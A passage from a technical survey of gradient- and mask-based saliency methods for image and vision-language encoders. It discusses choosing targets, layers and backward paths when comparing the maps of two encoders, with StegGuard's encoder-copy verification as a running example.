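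A distance map is a proxy map too. By the chain rule, the gradient of the squared distance D at the modified image is

∂D/∂A_k,ij(x') = 2 (f(x') − f(x)) · ∂f(x')/∂A_k,ij

Apart from the factor of 2, this is the gradient for the proxy p = f(x') − f(x). The equivalence holds for any differentiable encoder, pooled or not. In the example, the proxy is (0.5, 0), and each value in its map is half the corresponding value in the distance map calculated earlier.

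Before the ReLU, the distance map is therefore twice the difference between two proxy maps on x', one with the modified embedding as its proxy and one with the clean embedding. The clean embedding (1, 1) gives a map of 1, 1, 0 and 0.5. Subtracting this from the modified embedding's map of 1.5, 1, 0 and 0.75 removes the hooves, which affect both embeddings equally, and leaves 0.5 at the top left and 0.25 at the bottom right, so the old whiskers stay hot.

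### Triplets of training images

Chen and colleagues use the triplet loss, a common training loss for embedding networks. It takes an anchor image a, an image b of the same class and an image n of another class:

loss = max(0, ||f(a) − f(b)||² − ||f(a) − f(n)||² + m)

The loss is zero once the anchor is closer to b than to n by at least a constant margin m. The embeddings have length 1.

When the loss is above zero, its gradient with respect to f(a) is 2(f(n) − f(b)). The anchor's embedding cancels out, so this is another proxy map, with f(n) − f(b) as the proxy. The loss falls as the match improves, so the formula gives positive weights to channels that would move the anchor towards the wrong class. The map can still highlight the right object, because the features that distinguish two species of bird are usually on the bird.

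One triplet represents only a tiny part of what the network learned, so the researchers average the channel weights over 50 triplets for each anchor and keep only the 50 highest-weighted of the 2,048 channels. They tested this on CUB200, a set of about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, using 100 species for training and the other 100 for testing. They measured the share of the map's heat inside a box around the bird. EmbeddingCAM's evaluation follows the same design.

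| Method | Heat inside the box | Uniform map in the same study |
|---|---|---|
| One triplet, all channels | 0.615 | 0.543 |
| 50 triplets, all channels | 0.643 | 0.543 |
| 50 triplets, top 50 channels | 0.760 | 0.543 |
| One triplet, Grad-CAM++ | 0.772 | 0.543 |
| EmbeddingCAM, own embedding | 0.776 | 0.522 |
| EmbeddingCAM, class mean | 0.789 | 0.522 |

Averaging over triplets helped much less than discarding channels. The top channel alone scored 0.68, better than all 2,048 combined. Grad-CAM++ is a variant that computes the channel weights with higher derivatives. With one triplet, it did slightly better than ordinary Grad-CAM with 50 triplets and selected channels, but it took five to ten times as long. Chen and colleagues attribute its advantage to negative gradients affecting it less. EmbeddingCAM's results fit this explanation, because selecting the top 50 channels lowered its score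 with the image's own embedding from 0.776 to 0.757. The two studies' uniform maps differ, so small differences between their scores mean little.

The EmbeddingCAM paper also describes its scores as more stable, with standard deviations below 0.01, compared with 0.152 for the best ordinary Grad-CAM version with triplets. But its standard deviations measure variation between eight retrained networks, while the 0.152 comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained one network and report how much its score varied. The figures therefore don't show which method's maps are more consistent from image to image.

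In exploratory experiments, Chen and colleagues also tried the distance between two images as the target. It was less accurate than the difference between the two distances in a triplet, which was much less accurate than the triplet loss. They give no numbers. The gap between the distance difference and the triplet loss is puzzling, because whenever the loss is above zero, the two differ only by the constant m and so have the same gradient. The gap must come from the choice of triplets or some other detail of the experiments.

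The finding about pairwise distance is a weak argument against distance maps. Two photographs of different birds also differ in background, pose and lighting, all of which affect the distance between their embeddings. A clean image and its modified copy differ only in the modification, so comparing them doesn't require a third image to cancel irrelevant differences. The measure of success also differs. If someone hides a message in the sky above a bird, a good distance map may have no heat inside the bird's bounding box. Relying on a single comparison is still a problem, however, because one hidden message is as small a sample as one triplet.

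A new test image comes with no triplets, so Chen and colleagues store the channel weights for every training image. For a test image, they find the training image with the closest embedding and apply its weights to the test image's activations. Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models*, object that this explains why training images are similar, not why the test images are. Two encoders being compared may also retrieve different neighbours. Their maps could then differ because of the neighbours' weights, even if both encoders respond to the test image in much the same way.

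### Similarity to a second image

A target can also be the similarity between the embeddings of two images, x and y. With the dot product, the proxy for x is f(y). With cosine similarity, the channel weights can be negative, as in the hoof example, and can erase an important region from the map.

In *GAM*, Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues (2021) measured how much the choice between the dot product and the cosine matters. They took 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, each pair from the same class, drew a box around the highest-valued part of each map and calculated its overlap with the true box around the object. For a ResNet-101, Grad-CAM scored 57.3% with the dot product but only 39.1% with the cosine. Their own method, gradient activation maps (GAM), sets negative gradients to zero and then multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell. It scored 57.9% with the dot product and 57.1%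 with the cosine.

The nearly equal scores of GAM and Grad-CAM with the dot product make sense. ResNet's pooled activations are never negative, so the gradients of the dot product are never negative either, and every cell of a channel has the same gradient. The two methods should therefore produce the same map when they use one layer. Grad-CAM++ did well with triplets but scored below 1% with the dot product. It passes the target through an exponential function, and the resulting values can become extremely large when the dot product is large.

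Setting negative gradients to zero is riskier with a distance target because it discards the channels that the modification weakened. Zheng and colleagues keep both directions by using absolute differences. Their proxy, calculated component by component, is |f(x) − f(y)| for two images of different classes and 1 − |f(x) − f(y)| for two images of the same class. With the first formula, an encoder's map would no longer be blank when the modification only removes something, but it would highlight whatever remains of the weakened pattern. For example, if a square covers one of two patches of whiskers, the map highlights the other patch.

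Similarity to the clean image is also a poor substitute for distance. A clean image and a faintly modified copy have almost the same embedding, so the map from their dot product is nearly the same as the map from the image's own embedding and shows little about the modification.

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, point out a problem with altering both images of a pair at once. Suppose two garments match because each has a special button. Covering one button lowers the similarity, but covering both may leave it high, which contradicts the first result. Keeping one image fixed avoids this. They also show that location alone can be an incomplete explanation. If a necklace matches a ring, a map that highlights the necklace adds little, because the picture contains nothing else, whereas the word "golden" explains the match. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026),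 in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, find such properties without labels. They move the embeddings along directions that represent concepts and measure how much the similarity changes.

### Splitting a similarity into its dimensions

Face verification systems accept two photographs as showing the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. Users may want to know what counted for and against the match. For embeddings of length 1, the cosine is a sum of products, one for each dimension, and some methods sort these products into evidence for and against a match.

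*Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called xSSAB. It divides the system's threshold equally among the N dimensions. If f_k(x) f_k(y) reaches threshold/N, dimension k supports the match, and otherwise it opposes the match. The proxy for the similarity map is f(y) with every opposing component set to zero, and the dissimilarity map uses only the opposing components. Both maps show gradients at the pixels of x, not at a convolutional layer. xSSAB takes about 0.24 seconds per map, compared with about 12 seconds for xFace, which covers parts of the faces and runs the network 2,260 times. However, xFace did better at locating patches that the researchers had pasted into faces.

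Pixel gradients tend to be noisy. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) explain in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* that the gradient of the similarity score can fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the image, or shrink almost to zero as it passes back through the network. The dimension that matters most to the decision may then barely show up in the map.

Their method, FGGB, computes a separate gradient map G_k for each dimension of the embedding. It takes the absolute values, scales each map to the same overall size, and only then combines them:

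S = Σ_k (|G_k| / ||G_k||) × (w_k − threshold/N)

Here w_k is the contribution of dimension k to the cosine similarity. The positive part of S is the similarity map and the negative part is the dissimilarity map. The scaling makes a dimension's influence on the map depend on its share of the similarity instead of the size of its gradient. The drawback is that this discards the gradient's size, which can reflect the dimension's real sensitivity to the image.

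Lu and colleagues tested the maps with deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and measures verification accuracy, so a good map has a low score. Insertion adds pixels in the same order, so a good map has a high score. The table gives the results in percent for ArcFace, a face recognition network, on the LFW dataset. CorrRISE is another method that hides parts of the image.

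| Method | Similarity map, deletion | Similarity map, insertion | Dissimilarity map, deletion | Dissimilarity map, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xFace | 25.73 | 86.79 | 75.53 | 92.64 |
| CorrRISE | 24.51 | 86.80 | 81.36 | 89.81 |
| xSSAB | 25.98 | 84.49 | 49.72 | 93.44 |
| FGGB | 24.18 | 86.28 | 44.03 | 93.35 |

FGGB improves on xSSAB in three of the four columns. All four methods have similar scores for similarity maps. The large differences are in deletion for dissimilarity maps, where both gradient methods do far better than the methods that hide parts of the image. FGGB had the best deletion score for dissimilarity maps on all three datasets in the study, but the best insertion score on only one.

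Noise is less of a problem for Grad-CAM style maps because they average the gradient over each activation map, which smooths it. For a pooled embedding, the gradient is already uniform across each activation map.

Splitting the similarity by dimension makes the result depend on the axes of the embedding, which is a bigger problem for comparing encoders than for explaining one. Suppose an encoder gives two faces the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.3, or 0.15 per dimension. Both products are 0.48, so both dimensions count toward a match. If both embeddings are rotated by 45 degrees, to about (0.14, 0.99) and (−0.14, 0.99), the similarity is still 0.96, but the products are −0.02 and 0.98, so one dimension now counts against a match. Two encoders that give every pair of faces the same similarity could therefore have different dissimilarity maps. The absolute differences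 in Zheng and colleagues' proxies have the same problem.

### Hiding parts of the image

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, don't use gradients at all. They hide random parts of the image and measure how similar the embedding remains to the original one. The importance of pixel (i, j) is

R_ij = average over masks M of [ cos(f(x), f(x ⊙ M)) × M_ij ]

where ⊙ multiplies each pixel by its mask value, which is 0 for a hidden pixel, 1 for a visible one and in between near the edges of a hidden area. A pixel scores highly if the embedding stays similar whenever that pixel is visible. Even an irrelevant pixel gets a positive score, equal to the average similarity times the average mask value, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

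The cosine with the original embedding works here because masked images are far from the original. At the unmodified image, its plain gradient would be zero, as it is for a distance. A dot product with a fixed proxy avoids this zero gradient.

Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks. By their formula, N ≥ −ln(δ/2) / (2t²), this keeps the error of each score below t ≈ 0.03 with 99% probability (δ = 0.01), not below 0.01 as they state. A bound of 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the actual errors may be smaller. But when two encoders' maps differ only slightly, repeating the calculation with new masks can show how much of the difference is chance.

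RELAX also estimates the uncertainty of each pixel's score from how much the similarity varies between masks. In one photograph of two birds, three widely used encoders all emphasised the bird in front with low uncertainty but disagreed about the one in the background. *REPEAT* (2024) builds on this method by estimating how certain it is that a pixel is important at all, instead of how uncertain its score is, and derives a new bound that requires fewer masks.

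### Reference sets

Similarity to an image's own embedding leaves open what the image is being compared with. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, make the comparison explicit with two sets of images. The corpus contains images of interest, such as dogs, and the foil contains images to contrast them with, such as cats or a random selection. Their method, COCOA, uses the target

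target = average cosine similarity to the corpus − average cosine similarity to the foil

This equals the dot product of the image's embedding, scaled to length 1, and a contrastive direction. That direction is the mean of the scaled corpus embeddings minus the mean of the scaled foil embeddings. A distance map has the same structure, with the modified image as the corpus and the clean image as the foil, but it does not scale the embeddings.

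Subtracting the foil's mean embedding removes whatever the image shares with images in general. In the two-channel example, suppose hooves are as common in the foil as in the image, and the foil's mean embedding is (0.5, 1). With unscaled embeddings, subtracting it from the image's embedding (1.5, 1) gives the proxy (1, 0), and the hooves disappear from the map.

Lin and colleagues tested four targets on a SimCLR encoder with ImageNet photographs. They used random masks to rank the pixels, then added pixels in that order and tracked the predicted probability of the corpus class, which was always the image's own class.

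| Target | Insertion score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.269 |
| Similarity to the image itself | 0.396 |
| Similarity to the image itself, minus foil | 0.424 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.394 |
| Similarity to the corpus, minus foil (COCOA) | 0.456 |

The foil improved both versions, but for an encoder trained on the small images of CIFAR-10, subtracting a foil from the image's similarity to itself made almost no difference. COCOA's advantage is clearest when the image and the corpus belong to different classes, for example when finding which parts of a dog resemble a cat. In that setting on CIFAR-10, COCOA scored 0.107, random order 0.070 and similarity to the image itself 0.039. The last score is expected to be low because similarity to the image itself picks out the parts that make a dog look like itself rather than like a cat.

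One of their experiments comes close to comparing a clean and a modified image. They used the original photograph as the corpus, 1,500 random images as the foil, and altered copies as the images to explain. For a springer spaniel, the map covered the dog's face in the original and in every altered copy that a classifier still labelled correctly. When they rotated the picture by 90 degrees, the classifier labelled it a llama and the heat moved to the body. A map from this target highlights what keeps a modified image similar to the original, while a distance map highlights what makes the two differ. If an encoder is insensitive to a modification, the distance is nearly zero and the distance map is uninformative, but the map of what the two images share can still be clear.

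### Text prompts and pairs of patches

Some models, the best known being CLIP, consist of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. Researchers can then use an image's similarity to a sentence as the proxy. This is the closest equivalent encoders have to the "nurse" score that two classifiers share, because researchers can give the same sentence to several models.

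*Expandable Modality Experts for Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) gives five models the same image and prompt, such as "pituitary, medical image", and takes the gradient of the cosine similarity between image and text. The paper cautions that the colours do not share a numerical scale across models and that the maps explain the similarity to the prompt, not the classification. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) makes a similar comparison of five models, using long descriptions and gradients at the pixels. All five maps spread over several regions of the image, and the paper treats them mainly as illustrations.

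Using the same prompt doesn't guarantee the same target, however, because each model turns the prompt into a vector with its own text encoder. Two maps can therefore differ because the models represent the word "tumor" differently. Encoders trained on images alone, such as MAE, have no text encoder, so they can't be compared this way. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) documents that published methods with an image-text score as the target also differ in which internal values they use when computing the score's gradient.

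All the maps so far are first-order, meaning that they divide a similarity among the regions of one image. A similarity depends on combinations, though. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, divide it among pairs, each consisting of one part of the first input and one part of the second. For pooled embeddings and the dot product, the contribution of cell i in image x and cell j in image y is

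C_ij = (1/Z²) Σ_k A_k,i(x) A_k,j(y)

In the whisker example, the dot product of the modified and clean embeddings is 2.5. The old whiskers matched with themselves contribute 1, and so do the hooves matched with themselves. The new whiskers at the bottom right of the modified image, matched with the old ones at the top left of the clean image, contribute the remaining 0.5. A first-order map shows this 0.5 at the bottom right but not which part of the clean image it matches.

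For deeper networks, Moeller and colleagues average the gradients of each encoder along a path from an uninformative input, such as a black image, to the real one. The contributions add up approximately to the similarity if the uninformative inputs have near-zero similarity to everything. They show that an earlier second-order version of Grad-CAM is a special case. In CLIP models, they find that phrases match the corresponding objects and that mismatches lower the score, but the quality of the matches varies greatly between types of object. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) pursues the same goal with a game-theoretic measure of how much two parts contribute together beyond what each contributes alone.

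Second-order maps could help with hidden messages because they distinguish a region that matches itself from one that matches something elsewhere. They can't match a patch under encoder A with a patch under encoder B, because a dot product between embeddings from different spaces has no meaning. Each encoder needs its own table of pairs, and we then compare the tables.

### Choosing a target for two encoders

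Two independent encoders share no coordinates, but they can process the same images. A fair target is therefore one that a researcher can specify with images, from which each encoder computes its own proxy.

| Target | Proxy | What it needs | What the map locates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | f(x') − f(x) | A modified copy | Features that the modification strengthened |
| Own embedding | f(x) | Nothing else | Everything that contributes to the embedding |
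| Class mean | Mean embedding of a class | Labelled images | What resembles the class |
| Triplet loss | f(n) − f(b) | Labelled images | What resembles n more than b |
| Second image | f(y) | Another image | What the two images share |
| Reference sets | Corpus mean − foil mean | Two sets of images | What resembles the corpus more than the foil |
| Text | Embedding of a prompt | A matching text encoder | What fits the description |

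Distance is the right target for testing whether two encoders respond to a particular modification in the same way, which is the question for StegGuard, because none of the other targets isolates the modification. The change-weighted version locates the response better.

The image's own embedding is the simplest choice for the broader question of whether two encoders rely on the same parts of an ordinary photograph, but agreement between their maps is weak evidence. Each map is highest where many strong channels are active, which in most photographs is probably the main object, so two quite different encoders could easily agree. Subtracting a foil makes the test stricter by removing what each encoder finds in almost any image. The target is then f(x) · (u − v), where u is the image's own embedding scaled to length 1, v is the mean of the foil embeddings after the same scaling, and both are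 held constant. Using cosine similarity instead of the dot product would lose the u term, because the gradient of an image's cosine similarity to itself is zero.

Both encoders should get the same foil images, and repeating the comparison with a second set shows how much the result depends on the choice of foils. Foils can also make the question more specific. Two encoders might highlight the same dog when the foils are random photographs, but different parts of it when the foils are other dogs.

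## Choosing the layer and the backward path

After choosing a target, researchers have to decide where in the network the gradient should stop. The same encoder, image and target can give very different maps at the last convolutional layer, an earlier layer and the pixels.

Ren and colleagues don't make clear which kind of map they used for StegGuard. They describe a gradient that runs back to the input image but call the result GradCAM. A gradient at the input has a value for every colour channel of every pixel, whereas Grad-CAM has one value for each cell of a coarse grid. The paper describes a red area in the upper right corner of the original encoder's map. That sounds more like Grad-CAM than pixel gradients, which tend to look like speckle, but this isn't conclusive.

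### From the last layer to the pixels

For an image 224 pixels wide, a ResNet-50's four stages end with grids 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells wide, so each cell corresponds to a block 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide. StegGuard's query images come from STL-10, whose photographs are only 96 pixels wide. Unless Ren and colleagues enlarged them, a standard ResNet's last grid is 3 by 3, and the "upper right corner" could be a single cell.

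Using an earlier layer gives a finer grid, but the map becomes less specific to the target. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's ability to separate classes in a ResNet dropped markedly at shallower layers. Two older gradient methods that map back to the pixels gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog". Pixel maps of two encoders might therefore agree simply because both trace the outlines in the photograph.

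Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) argue for using intermediate layers. On a ResNet-50, their best hidden-layer maps scored 0.706 on the insertion test (higher is better) and 0.044 on the deletion test (lower is better), compared with 0.684 and 0.147 for Grad-CAM. The comparison somewhat favours the hidden layers, because their figures are each the best of many layers and variants, while Grad-CAM had one setting. The result also depends on the backward method. The best maps used DeepLift, which compares activations with those for a blank image. With plain gradients, the best hidden layer scored only 0.531 for insertion, well below Grad-CAM.

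Gradients at hidden layers can also contain noise in a repeating pattern. Many networks shrink their grids with convolutions that move two cells at a time, so a 2 by 2 filter applies only one of its four weights to each input cell. If those weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, the gradient is 1 at three of every four cells and −1 at the fourth, even for a uniform image. Grad-CAM's averaging hides this pattern, but it remains in methods that keep the gradient cell by cell. Herdt and colleagues replaced these convolutions with smoother substitutes trained to imitate the originals. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell only from 76.15% to 76.05%, but across the ImageNet networks, deletion scores for the hidden layers were 11.8% worse on average, possibly because the original networks rely on some pixels more than their neighbours.

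### The cost of averaging over positions

Averaging a channel's gradient across cells loses no information at the last layer of a pooled encoder, but in other networks the gradient can differ from cell to cell.

The whisker channel from the modified image has activations of 4 at the top left and 2 at the bottom right. In this example, the output is the sum of the top two cells only.

| Cell | Activation | Gradient | Grad-CAM | Cell-by-cell product |
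|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, so Grad-CAM highlights the bottom right cell, which has no effect on the output. It can also miss cells that do affect the output. If the output is the top left cell minus the bottom right one, the gradients are 1 and −1, which average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank even though the output is 2.

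Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose the method in the last column. HiResCAM skips the averaging:

map_ij = Σ_k (∂y/∂A_k,ij) × A_k,ij

They prove that this map shows exactly which cells raise the score, and by how much, if it uses the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows. They know of no gradient method with such a guarantee for networks with more layers after the activation maps. HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer of networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer, such as standard ResNets and DenseNets. Choosing between them therefore makes no difference for StegGuard's ResNets if their embeddings are the pooled activations. It could matter for a VGG-16, one of the architectures that Ren and colleagues used for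 stolen copies, because a standard VGG-16 doesn't average its final grid down to one value per channel.

People may well prefer Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, even though they are less faithful. Draelos and Carin showed crowdsourced workers pairs of maps from a ResNet-34 rebuilt without the pooling. For dogs, the workers judged the Grad-CAM map larger 71% of the time and the HiResCAM map larger 14% of the time. For most kinds of object, the workers also found Grad-CAM more focused on the object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the true outlines slightly more, at 31.8% against 29.1%. But a network can use the rails to recognise a train, and then a faithful map should miss the train. Overlap with the object therefore doesn't measure faithfulness, and the earlier scores for heat inside a box around a bird have the same limitation.

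In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the averaging problem on a network that provably ignores part of the image. They modified a VGG-16 so that its last grid was 14 by 14, fixed every weight leading out of the bottom nine rows of that grid at zero, and trained the network on ImageNet. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, therefore could not affect the answer. The network still classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% for a version without this restriction.

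They then made 200 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same species at the bottom. For each saliency map, they divided the L2 norm of the ignored part by the L2 norm of the whole map.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

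A completely uniform map would score about 49% (the square root of 0.24) on this measure, as these percentages are not shares of the heat. The correct score is zero, so Grad-CAM does much better than a uniform map but is still clearly wrong. It also passes the usual tests with randomised weights, so those tests would not reveal the fault.

HiResCAM's map is blank here over the bottom 61% of the image, although the network uses pixels in more than half of that area. The five rows of cells that still count correspond to the top 80 rows of pixels, but each convolution takes in neighbouring cells, so pixels as far down as row 170 can affect them. Since pixels up to 90 pixels outside a cell's own block can affect it, even a faithful map of cells is only a rough map of pixels.

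The cell-by-cell product also works for distance maps. The change-weighted map becomes

map_ij = Σ_k (∂D/∂A_k,ij(x')) × (A_k,ij(x') − A_k,ij(x))

This gives the same map as before at the last layer of a pooled encoder, and the product from the two-pixel example at the pixels. Comparing the map's total with 2D at several layers shows how far back the linear approximation holds. The chosen layer has to carry all the information that reaches the embedding. In a ResNet, it should be the end of a block, because a shortcut carries part of the signal around the convolutions inside the block.

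### Tokens in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, the vector for each patch is called a patch token. The common ViT-B/16 model uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patch tokens. Most vision transformers also add a class token, a vector that belongs to no patch and collects information from all of them. To apply Grad-CAM, one arranges the patch tokens in their original grid and treats their k-th components as the activation map A_k.

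Saliency maps computed at the output of the last transformer layer, the obvious equivalent of the last convolutional layer, are often blank. In CLIP and many other models, the embedding comes from the class token alone, so the final patch tokens don't affect it and their gradient is exactly zero. The patch tokens one layer earlier do get a gradient, because the class token attends to them in the last layer.

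StegGuard's third original encoder is a ViT-B trained by MAE. If its embedding is the class token, the map must be computed at a layer before the final output. If the embedding is the average of the final patch tokens, the grid of those tokens works much as the final feature grid does in a pooled ResNet.

A transformer's activations can also be positive or negative, whereas those at the end of a standard ResNet are never negative. In a transformer, a negative activation multiplied by a negative channel weight produces positive heat, so a hot cell doesn't necessarily mean a pattern is strongly present there.

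### A gradient map for CLIP

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Grad-ECLIP* that plain Grad-CAM explains CLIP poorly. They used the similarity between an image and a text prompt as the target and computed the map at the second-to-last layer. The map often highlighted points unrelated to the prompt, and they concluded that the features in a vision transformer's layers are unsuitable for methods like Grad-CAM.

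Their alternative looks inside the last attention layer. An attention layer computes three vectors from each token, called a query, a key and a value. The better the class token's query q matches the key k_i of patch i, the larger that patch's attention weight a_i. The layer's output for the class token is the weighted sum of the values:

o = Σ_i a_i v_i

Grad-ECLIP takes the gradient of the similarity S at this output and uses it as the channel weights, w_c = ∂S/∂o_c. The heat at patch i is

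H_i = ReLU( λ_i Σ_c w_c v_ic )

where v_ic is component c of the patch's value. Using the attention weight a_i as λ_i would seem natural, since the cells before the ReLU would then add up to Σ_c w_c o_c, a linear approximation of what this layer contributes to the score. But CLIP's attention weights concentrate on very few patches, and the resulting map looks much like the attention weights themselves. Zhao and colleagues therefore rescale the matches between q and the keys to run from 0 to 1 and use those instead. The map becomes more readable but no longer divides up the score.

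The tests used ViT-B/16 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the correct class name as the prompt and CLIP's classification accuracy as the measure. The last column comes from a separate test on 12,419 images with outlined objects.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Hottest point on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 12.2% |
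| Attention rollout | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 13.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | −0.074 | 18.5% |
| Grad-ECLIP with λ_i = 1 | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 83.6% |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 89.0% |

The tests remove or add 0.5% of the pixels at a time for 100 steps, so deletion always leaves at least half the image and insertion never shows more than half. Even a random order would therefore score below zero, so a negative difference doesn't by itself mean that a method is worse than chance. The gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-ECLIP is still large, and most of it remains when λ_i is 1, so the main gain comes from taking the values and gradients inside the attention layer.

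Adding maps from earlier layers made Grad-ECLIP worse. In a test where CLIP had to find the image matching a caption, the difference fell from 0.033 with the last layer alone to −0.147 with all twelve.

A transformer normally splits its attention into several heads, each with its own attention weights. Zhao and colleagues merge the heads into one when drawing the map, which removes some surrounding context from the map. Merging also complicates comparisons between encoders because it changes the calculation, so the map describes a slightly different network from the one that produces the embedding.

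The same formula can be used with a distance D as its target, with ∂D/∂o_c as the channel weights. The values would then come from the modified image alone, so features that didn't change could again appear hot on the map. Replacing λ_i v_ic with the change in a_i v_ic between the two images should avoid this, but like the change-weighted map, it needs testing on real encoders.

### Attention rollout

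The attention weights of the last layer show which tokens the class token draws on, but by then each token already contains a mixture of others. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, a 2020 paper, introduced attention rollout to trace the mixture back to the original patches. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the version that is common for images. It averages the attention weights over the heads to get one table per layer, Ā, and mixes that equally with the identity matrix I, because each token also carries its old content forward:

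Â = 0.5 Ā + 0.5 I

Multiplying these tables from the last layer back to the first gives the share of each original patch in the final class token.

Suppose a transformer has two layers and two patches. In the first layer, patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second, the class token attends only to patch 2, so its attention weights are 1 for patch 2 and 0 for patch 1. In the rollout, half of the class token's final content is its own starting content and the other half comes from patch 2. Patch 2 is by then half patch 1, so each patch gets a share of 0.25.

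*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains that attention rollout assumes tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights. Real layers also transform the values and pass each token through a small nonlinear network, and the equal split between old and new content is a convention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as an approximation of how information spreads through attention, not as an exact account of the computation.

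Like the attention weights themselves, rollout doesn't depend on a target. It produces the same map for an image whether the target is a prompt, a class or a hidden message, so it can't replace a distance map.

### High-norm tokens and registers

Attention maps of many vision transformers contain isolated bright spots in empty parts of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced them to a few patch tokens whose norm (vector length) is about ten times that of the others. These tokens made up 2.37% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model. They appeared mainly in patches that resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

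High-norm tokens carry little information about their own patch but more about the whole image than normal tokens do. A simple classifier could recover the patch's position from 41.7% of normal tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. Given one random token per photograph, a classifier identified the aircraft model 79.1% of the time from a high-norm token and 17.1% from a normal one. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. A saliency map may therefore highlight a patch of sky for reasons unrelated to the sky.

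"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes training the network with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and aren't used in the final output. This eliminates the high-norm patch tokens. With registers, a method that locates objects from DINOv2's features succeeded on 55.4% of one set of photographs, up from 35.3%. On the same test, registers slightly lowered the success rate for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%, so cleaner maps don't improve every use of the features.

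Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to do this without retraining. In an OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active wherever a high-norm token was about to form. By changing where those neurons were active, the researchers could move the bright spots to any patch. Moving the activity to an extra token outside the image cleaned up the attention maps and left classification accuracy unchanged at 76.4% in the larger of two OpenCLIP models. Switching the neurons off lowered the smaller model's accuracy on the same task by about 20%. The network evidently depends on the stored information, but it matters little which patch holds it.

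This means that two encoders with nearly the same output can have bright spots in different places. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's maps but found that the problem varies between models. Darcet and colleagues had seen high-norm tokens only in the three largest of the DINOv2 models they trained, but the later study also found them in small models of other families. A large DINOv2 model had a bright artefact in its attention map at a token with an ordinary norm, so checking norms alone can miss some artefacts. In Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, high-norm tokens clustered in meaningful parts of the image.

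High-norm tokens can also distort gradient maps. Grad-CAM multiplies channel weights by activations, so a token with ten times the usual norm can dominate the map. Subtracting the clean image's activations removes the spot this creates if it is the same in both images. If the modification moves the spot to another patch, the difference map will show a strong positive cell and a strong negative one, even if neither patch contains anything important.

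### Matching a ResNet with a vision transformer

No layer in a ResNet corresponds exactly to a layer in a vision transformer, so it is better to compare them at the last point where each network still has a grid that feeds into the embedding. This is the output of the last convolutional block in a ResNet, and the values in the last attention layer in a transformer with a class token. Matching layers by depth is a poor choice because a cell halfway through a ResNet depends on a limited area of the image, whereas a transformer can mix distant patches in its first layer.

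Average pooling is a weighted sum in which every cell has the same weight, 1/Z. If we treat a ResNet's activations as the values, Grad-ECLIP with λ_i = 1 is therefore the same as ordinary Grad-CAM, apart from a constant factor. This lets a researcher use one formula for both encoders. Zhao and colleagues also apply Grad-ECLIP directly to the ResNet version of CLIP, which ends in an attention layer instead of average pooling.

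The grids still differ, with 7 by 7 cells for ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 for ViT-B/16. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of the transformer's map gives both maps the same resolution. Using the ResNet's 14 by 14 stage would also match the grids, but that stage is further from the embedding and its gradients vary with position, so switching to it would change more than the resolution.

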